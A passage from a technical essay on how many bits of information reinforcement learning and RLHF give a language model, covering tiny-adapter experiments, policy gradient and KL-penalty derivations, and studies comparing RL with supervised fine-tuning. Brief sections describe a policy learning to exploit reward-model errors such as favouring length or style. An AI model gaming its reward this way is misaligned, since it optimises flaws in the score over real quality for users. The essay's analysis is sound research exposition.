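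In supervised training on two large collections of example answers, by contrast, high-rank adapters kept up with full training, but lower-rank adapters began to fall behind after a certain number of steps, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Schulman would expect this if the small adapters were running out of capacity. He estimates that such datasets carry about 1 bit per token, which is the amount a model needs to memorise them and more than it needs to learn their general patterns.

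He also predicts that an adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining. That training used 5.3 million rollouts and so provided at most 5.3 million bits.

Schulman notes that one bit is a maximum, and that a policy that never gets a reward learns nothing. He adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods, because an algorithm that trained the model to predict both its environment and its reward could learn more from each attempt.

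The match between rank-1 and full training only loosely tests Schulman's count of 320,000 bits, because the adapter would have matched full training even if the policy had absorbed several times that many. Tan and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen models could store at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, Schulman's adapter would have room for 6 million bits, nearly 20 times his count.

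### Adapters of a few hundred bits

Morris and colleagues made the test much stricter with a method called TinyLoRA, which starts with fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers that set how much of each matrix to add to the model's layers, and all the layers can share the same few numbers. With 13 trainable numbers of 16 bits each, the adapter takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward for matching the correct answer exactly raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 trainable parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 and 84 per cent with the same numbers of parameters.

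Some of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may come from fixing how the model presents its answers or from other details of the test. For a different set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used another team's score for the untrained model, 88.2 per cent, and against that baseline training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. The results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. Over six mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2.

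The original model, the fixed random matrices and 208 bits determine the trained model, so whatever it learned during training must fit in those 208 bits. The rewards could have provided tens of thousands of bits.

The result depends heavily on the starting model. Llama needed about 500 parameters to reach 85 per cent on GSM8K and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge, so training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

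### What a small adapter proves

An adapter's size limits how much information it can hold. The size doesn't measure how much information the same training would put into a full model, which also has room for accidental details. It also doesn't show that the adapter is small because the reward was sparse.

The quality of the base model could explain much of it. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small pretrained language model that learned to classify film reviews when training could vary only 0.43 to 0.62 per cent as many numbers as the model had adjustable weights. Small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14 to 32 per cent. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differed and a "positive" or "negative" label also carries at most 1 bit.

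In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola add random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, score each altered version, and decide each answer by a vote among the best few. On large models, this is competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Choosing 20 versions out of 300 takes only 103 bits, so a good base model may need very little information to improve. But when *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 18 models, it found lasting improvements in only 12. On average, only a fifth of the selected versions still helped on new problems.

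A small adapter can be trained with dense, token-by-token feedback, so its size doesn't show how much information its training supplied. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a teacher model with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They then had the teacher grade every token generated by a student with a TinyLoRA adapter, and rounded the student's few parameters to save space. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, with an adapter that took on average 14,796 times fewer bits to describe. On mathematics, this grading gave about 10 per cent more reward than training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter trained to copy the token probabilities of a model that had been through reinforcement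 learning matched that model's accuracy after only 100 problems.

Tan and colleagues directly measured how much information training stored in an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with either supervised training or GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each rollout's reward with the average for its prompt. Both methods brought accuracy to about 94 per cent. The researchers then checked how much better each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than other answers of the same kind. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57. These figures exclude the general skill of adding, which helps equally on new sums. The adapter had room for millions of bits, so its size gave almost no indication of how much it had stored.

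In a second task, the researchers hid secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the bits in these codes, and GRPO stored none. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for a code that appeared 64 times, but at most 10 were right, so it was rarely rewarded. When the secret was an eight-digit number, GRPO never sampled the right answer.

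But GRPO did store some of the answers to the sums, because the model already got most of the sums right. Each time it answered correctly, the update made the whole answer more likely, including every digit. The reward supplied at most 1 bit of information, and the rest came from the answer the model had generated. The one-bit limit therefore restricts what a policy can learn about answers it rarely gives, but doesn't stop it from memorising answers it gives often.

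### Scores from a reward model

The reinforcement learning in all these adapter experiments used verifiable rewards, where each new rollout is checked against the truth. In RLHF, a reward model scores the rollouts instead, and developers can have it score as many as their compute allows.

Scoring more answers with the reward model adds no new information from people. After training, the reward model's fixed parameters determine its score for any answer, and those parameters came from the labellers' comparisons and from pretraining. The policy can therefore learn no more about human preferences from the scores than the reward model got from those two sources. For InstructGPT, the comparisons contribute at most a few hundred thousand bits. Pretraining may also contribute a good deal, since web text is full of people praising and criticising each other's writing.

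Additional rollouts add no information from the labellers, but the policy can still keep learning about the reward model itself. A score can carry more information than a pass or fail because it can take many values. If the policy can distinguish 1,000 levels, each score carries up to about 10 bits. After enough rollouts, the policy may learn very precisely what the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes, such as favouring long answers.

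Schulman's limit also applies to RLHF, with the higher figure of 10 bits for each score. One scored answer for each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage would provide at most 310,000 bits, which a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model could easily hold. By this argument, small adapters should work for RLHF too, but the mathematics experiments don't test that.

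## Why a few bits can change behaviour so much

A few tens of thousands of judgements visibly change how a model answers, even though they provide few bits of information. Part of the reason is that next-token training and reinforcement learning calculate their updates in the same basic way, but from different text and with different weights.

### The two gradients

A training program changes a model's parameters by following a gradient, the direction that increases some quantity fastest. In next-token training, that quantity is the log-probability of a text $y$ that somebody else wrote:

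$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Every term in the sum has a weight of one.

Reinforcement learning increases the average reward of the model's own answers, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

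This is the policy gradient, and a program can estimate it by sampling some answers and scoring them. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. The reason is that $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the model's own answers, because their probabilities always sum to one. If the baseline is the average reward for the prompt, the reward becomes the advantage $A$:

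$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out what one such step does to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If the answer contains token $y_t$ and the model gave each token $v$ a probability of $p_v$, the logit of $v$ changes by

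$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\left(\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - p_v\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for the token in the answer and 0 for all others. Setting $A = 1$ and taking $y_t$ from existing text gives the next-token update.

Suppose an answer to the six-year-old begins "To reach the moon, people needed", and there are only three possible continuations. The table shows the changes, in units of the step size, first for a demonstration that continues with "rockets" and then for a rollout in which the model wrote "relativity" and got an advantage of −1.

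| Token | Probability | Change after the demonstration | Change after the bad rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rockets | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| spaceships | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| relativity | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The demonstration pushes "spaceships" down twice as hard as "relativity" only because the model had given "spaceships" twice the probability. The bad rollout pushes down "relativity", the word the model wrote, and raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities.

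The policy gradient can also correct mistakes that never occur in the training text. If the model tends to follow one technical sentence with a whole lecture, it will do so in some of its rollouts, and low scores will make the lecture less likely. If demonstrations written for children never contain such a sentence, next-token training on them gives the model no direct practice at recovering from one.

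When good answers are rare, most of the updates make bad answers less likely. If one rollout in ten gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.1, so the good rollout has an advantage of 0.9 and each of the others has −0.1. The one success therefore gets as much weight as the nine failures combined.

The formula also explains why features unrelated to the reward average out, as Morris and colleagues describe. Since $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero, the policy gradient equals the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$, and any part of $\nabla \log \pi$ that doesn't vary with the reward contributes nothing. If half of the answers open with "Sure!" and are no better or worse than the rest, some rollouts raise the probability of that opening and others lower it by the same total amount.

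This cancellation takes many rollouts. If half of the answers are good, and half open with "Sure!" regardless of quality, eight rollouts typically leave a random push on the opening about 35 per cent as large as the push on a feature that perfectly predicts the reward. With 800 rollouts, the figure is 3.5 per cent.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that next-token training can itself be read as a policy gradient for an episode of one token. The gradient for the true token $x_t$ can be rewritten as

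$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a = x_t]}{\pi_\theta(a)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

so the implied reward is one divided by the token's probability if the model picks the true token, and zero for every other token. A true token with a probability of 0.01 would earn a reward of 100. The model would pick it only once in 100 tries, but next-token training doesn't have to wait, because the text supplies the token every time. In exchange, the preceding words come from the document instead of from the model.

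### What the KL penalty aims for

RLHF normally maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, and it's possible to write down the policy that does this best. Putting both terms under one average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

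The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, produces a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy doesn't affect the first term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

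$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10 per cent of the time, the reward is 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and $\beta = 0.2$. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^5$, or about 148, for good answers and 1 for bad ones. The weights are 0.1 × 148 = 14.8 for good answers and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for bad ones, so the share of good answers rises to 14.8 / 15.7, or 94 per cent.

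The KL divergence of this policy from the reference model is

$$0.943 \ln \frac{0.943}{0.1} + 0.057 \ln \frac{0.057}{0.9} \approx 1.96 \text{ nats} \approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

Even a policy that gave only good answers would need a divergence of just 3.3 bits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the minimum divergence needed for complete success is $-\log$ of the reference model's success rate. In this example, raising the share of good answers from 94 to 100 per cent would lower the penalised objective from 0.551 to 0.539.

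A shift of 2.8 bits turns a model that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds, because the reference model can already write the good answer. Selecting the best tenth of the answers the model already writes takes about 3 bits, whereas specifying a 300-token answer from scratch would take about 900, using Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token for web text.

The divergence measures how far the policy moves on one prompt, not how many bits labellers have to supply. Labels are noisy, so it may take many comparisons to find out which answers are good. But a rule such as "use simple words with children" can change the answers to thousands of prompts without the model having to learn it separately for each one.

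The formula also shows why the change can be so targeted. If two answers get the same reward, the exponential factor multiplies both equally, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose the reference model opens good answers with "People built" twice as often as with "Long ago". If the reward doesn't depend on which opening is used, the best policy will keep the two-to-one ratio.

Without the penalty, the objective gives the policy no reason to keep this variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one answer has the highest reward, the best policy for reward alone gives that answer every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Dymetman notes that with rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores the same as one that keeps the reference model's whole range of correct answers. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero without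 reaching it, the ideal policy approaches the second of these, the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

The formula is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards, since only the source of $r$ differs. But *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that practical algorithms optimise objectives that only approximate the one $\pi^*$ maximises. A trained policy may therefore differ noticeably from $\pi^*$, especially in how varied its outputs remain.

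### Covering the data or concentrating on good answers

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Next-token training minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the training text. The derivation above shows that KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own answers.

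Forward divergence heavily penalises a model for leaving out answers that are common in the target. If half of the target answers use a comic strip and the model gives those a probability of 0.1 per cent, the omission adds about 4.5 bits to the divergence. Reverse divergence multiplies the logarithm by the model's own probability, so the same term is close to zero. It penalises a model for writing answers that the target makes very unlikely. Next-token training therefore tends to cover everything in its data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on some of the high-reward answers.

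A model that could match its target exactly would do so under either divergence, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Dymetman built a small example of such a case. The model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is 1 if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences earn the reward, and the reference model produces one of these about 35 per cent of the time. The trained policy has access only to the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it has no general way to make the last token match the first.

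Minimising forward divergence from the ideal policy, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences in the same proportions as the reference model, gave a policy that produced a correct sequence only about 39 per cent of the time. It covered the correct sequences but also gave probability to many wrong ones. KL-penalised reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.2$ put 97 per cent of the policy's probability on just three sequences, 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. Real language models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows how concentration can happen but not how severe it is in practice.

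Developers can't easily switch to forward divergence, because minimising it requires samples from the ideal policy, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable to draw. SFT avoids this problem by using samples written by people, so the trained model covers whatever they wrote, including their mistakes and habits.

Some concentration on a narrower range of responses is useful in a chat assistant. A six-year-old asking about the moon needs one good explanation, and a model that reproduced the full variety of web pages on the subject would often give a bad one. Concentration is a drawback when users want many different poems, or when a mathematics problem requires several different attempts.

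### Few bits, but relevant ones

Reinforcement learning on a strong model often produces large gains within hundreds of steps, and sometimes within ten. One speculative explanation is that the number of bits matters less than how many of them concern the task.

Most of the text on a web page about Apollo 11 has little to do with explaining things to children, so for that skill most pretraining updates are noise. Pretraining may stop improving the skill once this noise overwhelms the small part of the updates that favours it. Reinforcement learning supplies only about one bit per answer, but that bit indicates whether the answer succeeded.

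Something partly analogous happens in pretraining when developers lower the learning rate near the end of a run. The smaller steps average out more of the random variation between batches, and the loss drops quickly. The model had already seen plenty of relevant text, but the larger steps were too noisy for it to use the finer patterns. Reinforcement learning would have a similar effect, concentrated on one kind of task, which would also explain why gains are often large on the tasks developers reward and small elsewhere.

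"Noise" has two meanings in this argument. In the policy gradient, the irrelevant part averages to zero, so more rollouts remove it. In next-token training, much of the irrelevant part is a consistent push towards predicting names and punctuation correctly, which more web text of the same kind wouldn't remove. For a model with limited time and capacity, next-token training therefore has a different goal as well as a noisier signal.

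Policy gradients are also noisy. Lambert notes that their variance is high when they are estimated from a few sampled answers, and higher still when most rewards are 0 or 1. The simpler algorithms also give every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains a wrong step but still reaches the right result, the update makes that step more likely too.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the average reward of a small group of rollouts is a noisy baseline for judging each one. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. At a success rate of 10 per cent, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 43 per cent of the time. A single reward is therefore relevant to the task but noisy, and the argument holds only for averages over many rollouts.

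The argument also assumes that the reward is correct. This is reasonable when a program checks the answer to a sum, though even then the check may miss faulty reasoning. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model that has learned to score length and style along with quality. The policy gradient reinforces whatever varies with the score and cannot distinguish a real improvement from a mistake in the reward model, so a preference bit can precisely target length or style instead of quality.

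### A task where judgements succeed and imitation fails

A controlled experiment shows how a few rewards can teach a model a task it failed to learn from millions of examples. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the final answer.

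Multiplying one number at a time is easy to learn, but giving the final product directly is extremely hard. Next-token training taught the models to show their working a quarter of the time, the same share as in the data, and those answers were correct. The rest of the time they guessed and gave a short answer. When they always output the most probable token, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after about 10 million examples.

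Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 per cent after a handful of sequences. A simplified calculation shows why it can be so fast. Long answers make up 25 per cent of the total and are always right, while short answers make up 75 per cent and are right half the time. Long answers therefore make up 25 / 62.5, or 40 per cent, of the correct answers. If a round of training moves the model to that share, it passes the threshold of about one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the model's most probable answer becomes a long one at that threshold.

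The model learned to multiply from next-token training. The rewards determined which of two habits it used, and selecting a habit that it already showed a quarter of the time takes at most 2 bits. More next-token training on the same data wouldn't have helped much, because a model that gave long answers more than a quarter of the time would have predicted that data less well.

Tsilivis and colleagues designed this task to separate the two kinds of training, and its reward is a check that involves no human judgement. They found similar behaviour when they trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF may work similarly when a base model can already write both child-friendly explanations and encyclopaedia entries, but these experiments don't test that.

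### Why the base model has to be good already

Reinforcement learning can select useful behaviour only if the model already produces some. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early in pretraining, the models' answers became longer but sometimes stayed wrong. Their proof for a simplified model also requires that worked examples are not exponentially rare in the pretraining data.

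The formula for the best policy has the same requirement, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities. The table repeats the worked example with $\beta = 0.2$ and different starting points.

| Good answers before training | Good answers under the best policy | KL divergence in bits | Average rollouts to find one at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 | 2 |
| 10% | 94% | 2.8 | 10 |
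| 1% | 60% | 3.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.73 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.009 | 100,000 |

A smaller $\beta$ would allow a bigger change in the last rows, but the policy would still have to sample a good answer before training could reinforce it. *SAGE* (2026) describes the resulting pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where training favours answers that were already likely under the reference model and reduces the probability of unusual lines of reasoning, even ones that might work.

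*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves this dependence formally. It defines coverage as the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. This is roughly the number of answers a program must draw from the base model to find a very good one by chance. In the worked example, the ratio is about 9.

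They prove that the number of answers any algorithm in their framework must generate is at least proportional to the smaller of this ratio and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This limit applies to computation, not feedback. An algorithm that seeks out informative answers can need few judgements even when coverage is poor, but it may have to generate an enormous number of candidates to find those answers. The proof covers a simple family of policies, so it doesn't establish exactly how much computation real language models need.

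A wide spread of answers isn't enough to make a good base model. Wu and colleagues changed the implied reward in next-token training so that some models concentrated more probability on the true token and others kept a flatter distribution. After pretraining on 500 billion tokens, further training on 100 billion and then reinforcement learning on mathematics, the more concentrated models did better, although the flatter ones might be expected to explore better. This held at both sizes for which Wu and colleagues report the comparison, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

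Learning a language from scratch is the extreme case. An untrained model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary has about one chance in $10^{50}$ of writing any particular ten-token sentence. Even if a trillion different sentences were acceptable, the chance would be about one in $10^{38}$. Practically every rollout would fail, so every advantage would be zero and the policy gradient would contain no information about English.

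Partial credit, such as rewarding real words before whole sentences, would help the model get started, but it would still supply far too few bits. If a large model stores trillions of bits, as the estimates for GPT-4 suggest, supplying them would take trillions of rollouts even if the reward for each rollout carried a full bit.

Human comparisons have a similar difficulty. A labeller can rank even nine strings of gibberish, which would give the reward model something to learn from, but the ranking would only show which string was least bad. The InstructGPT labellers could favour clear and helpful answers because the SFT model was already writing some.

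## What experiments show when imitation and preference training are compared

A model trained with RLHF usually differs from one trained by imitation in several ways at once. It learns from its own answers, it trains on bad answers as well as good ones, it receives a reward that distinguishes them, and it relies on extra labels from people. An experiment can isolate the effect of one difference only by holding the others fixed. Early RLHF projects mostly compared whole training procedures instead.

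### The gain over SFT

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned summarisation models on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then trained them further using about 65,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. A perfect imitator of the users would win about half the time, so better imitation could have improved the supervised model's result only slightly. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters.

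This comparison changed the data as well as the training method. Reddit users wrote their summaries without knowing the labellers' criteria, while the labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford a baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. RLHF beat imitation of the Reddit summaries, but imitation might have done as well if the labellers had written better summaries for the model to train on.

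In a smaller test in the same project, the researchers sampled many summaries of each post and kept the best one according to either the reward model or ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Only the scoring rule differed, so the benefit came from the human judgements in the reward model.

InstructGPT's measured gain depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. The comparison with the SFT model is a fairer test of preference feedback, and there labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4 per cent of the time.

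The Bradley-Terry formula converts 85 per cent into a gap of 1.7 points and 73.4 per cent into a gap of 1.0. On that scale, preference training supplied nearly 60 per cent of the improvement over GPT-3, and SFT supplied the rest. The split is rough, because the same formula would put the prompted GPT-3 slightly above the SFT model, whereas the labellers' overall results put it below. Training the RLHF model also used 33,000 extra rankings, so the comparison measures what preference training adds to SFT but doesn't show which method is the better use of labellers' time.

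Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the source of the demonstrations matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 29.8 per cent of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8 per cent, although the SFT model had trained on about 13,000 prompts. The public collections lean towards classification and short factual answers, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas. Choosing suitable demonstrations therefore made a large difference, even with the same loss function.

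### Better answers, less variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF keeps its advantage on unfamiliar prompts. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and human preference data, with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps separate the value of the reward model's judgements from the effects of reinforcement learning.

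On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-16 did best, RLHF came second and SFT last. The order was the same when the models summarised news articles, which none of them had trained on. All three scored lower on the news articles by similar amounts, so in this test RLHF didn't transfer any better than SFT.

RLHF did better on instruction following, where it beat both alternatives on every test set. All three methods' scores fell by about the same amount on a moderately unfamiliar set, but RLHF's fell much less than the others' on instructions with several steps that build on each other. Kirk and colleagues call the overall evidence on generalisation mixed, because RLHF's score sometimes fell slightly more than SFT's on milder shifts in the test data.

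A theoretical result gives some support for generalisation from a limited sample. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well, and it doesn't compare RLHF with SFT.

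RLHF improved the model's answers but made them less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 didn't reduce variety across posts on the measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF did.

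According to the formula for the best policy, a stronger KL penalty should bring back some of the SFT model's variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, performance and variety both fell, so the trained policy evidently wasn't the best policy that the formula describes.

These findings come from short summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between their instruction-following models, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers. SFT can affect variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs. In October 2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* linked reduced variety to a loss of steerability (how far a prompt can move a model away from its default perspective).

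### Fresh answers and negative examples

The experiments in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied the components of preference training more or less one at a time. To measure the effect of fresh, on-policy answers, the researchers kept the reward model and the size of each update the same, and changed how many answers the policy wrote before training on them. With 64 answers, every update used new text, while with 256, the later updates used text written before the earlier updates had changed the policy.

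To measure the effect of negative examples, one experiment compared SFT and DPO on the same preference pairs. SFT trained only on the chosen answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones, lowering their probability relative to that of the chosen answers. Neither method generated new text.

Some of the tasks used an artificial reward that depended only on the answer's length. When the reward favoured the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, training on fresh answers led to faster learning and better results, and DPO clearly beat SFT. When the reward favoured answers of about average length (203 tokens), using fresh answers made little difference and SFT did about as well as DPO. Imitation was enough when the starting model already gave most of its probability to good answers.

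The results on more realistic data were similar. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, a 1.4-billion-parameter model reached higher rewards with fresher answers. DPO also did better than SFT trained on the chosen answers, both on AlpacaFarm and with a 7-billion-parameter model on a larger dataset. Part of the reason may be that SFT on the chosen answers also raised the probability of the rejected ones. Two answers to the same prompt share many words and ideas, and SFT has no term that specifically lowers the probability of the rejected one.

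When good answers were rare in the length experiments, DPO on fresh pairs worked better than the other methods, so fresh answers and negative examples seem to help in different ways. Fresh answers show which parts of the policy's current behaviour need changing, and negative examples help to change them quickly.

On the realistic tasks, Tajwar and colleagues measured success with a "gold" reward model that stands in for human preferences. No people judged the outputs in these experiments. The results can therefore show which method increases a given reward faster, but people might like the answers less than the scores suggest.

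### Tasks whose rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison using verifiable rewards instead of preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time.

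Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

| Change at test time | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
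| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, new card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

A model that always answered with compass directions would fit the SFT training examples perfectly and fail almost every step of the test, so the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent doesn't mean that the SFT model lost the ability to navigate. But reinforcement learning also rewarded only compass directions during training, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model trained with it could still switch away from them.

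The comparison is less clean than the title suggests, because during reinforcement learning a checking program told the model whether its answer was right, and the model could try again. With ten rounds of checking, accuracy under the new card values rose by 5.99 points. With one round and the same amount of computation, it rose by only 0.48 points. Much of the benefit in the card game therefore depended on the chance to revise answers after they were checked.

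Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program couldn't extract an answer. But a model given too much SFT on one rule kept applying it, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore its ability to follow a different one.

### What the model forgets

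Reinforcement learning may keep a model flexible partly because it changes the model less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested it on unrelated skills such as programming and general knowledge. Because gentler training causes less forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss in the unrelated ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task, but the model lost much more of its earlier abilities, especially after training on mathematics.

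Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on prompts from the new task. A single curve fitted to the results of both methods explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments. Models trained with reinforcement learning stayed close to the original even though the researchers hadn't used a KL penalty.

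They investigated the cause in a much smaller network, which had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The new task was to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. For SFT, the researchers had to choose particular labels. If they labelled every even image "0", for example, the network would have to learn to output "0" even where it had been more likely to output another even digit. Reinforcement learning accepted whichever even digit the network was already most likely to output. Here the KL curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing.

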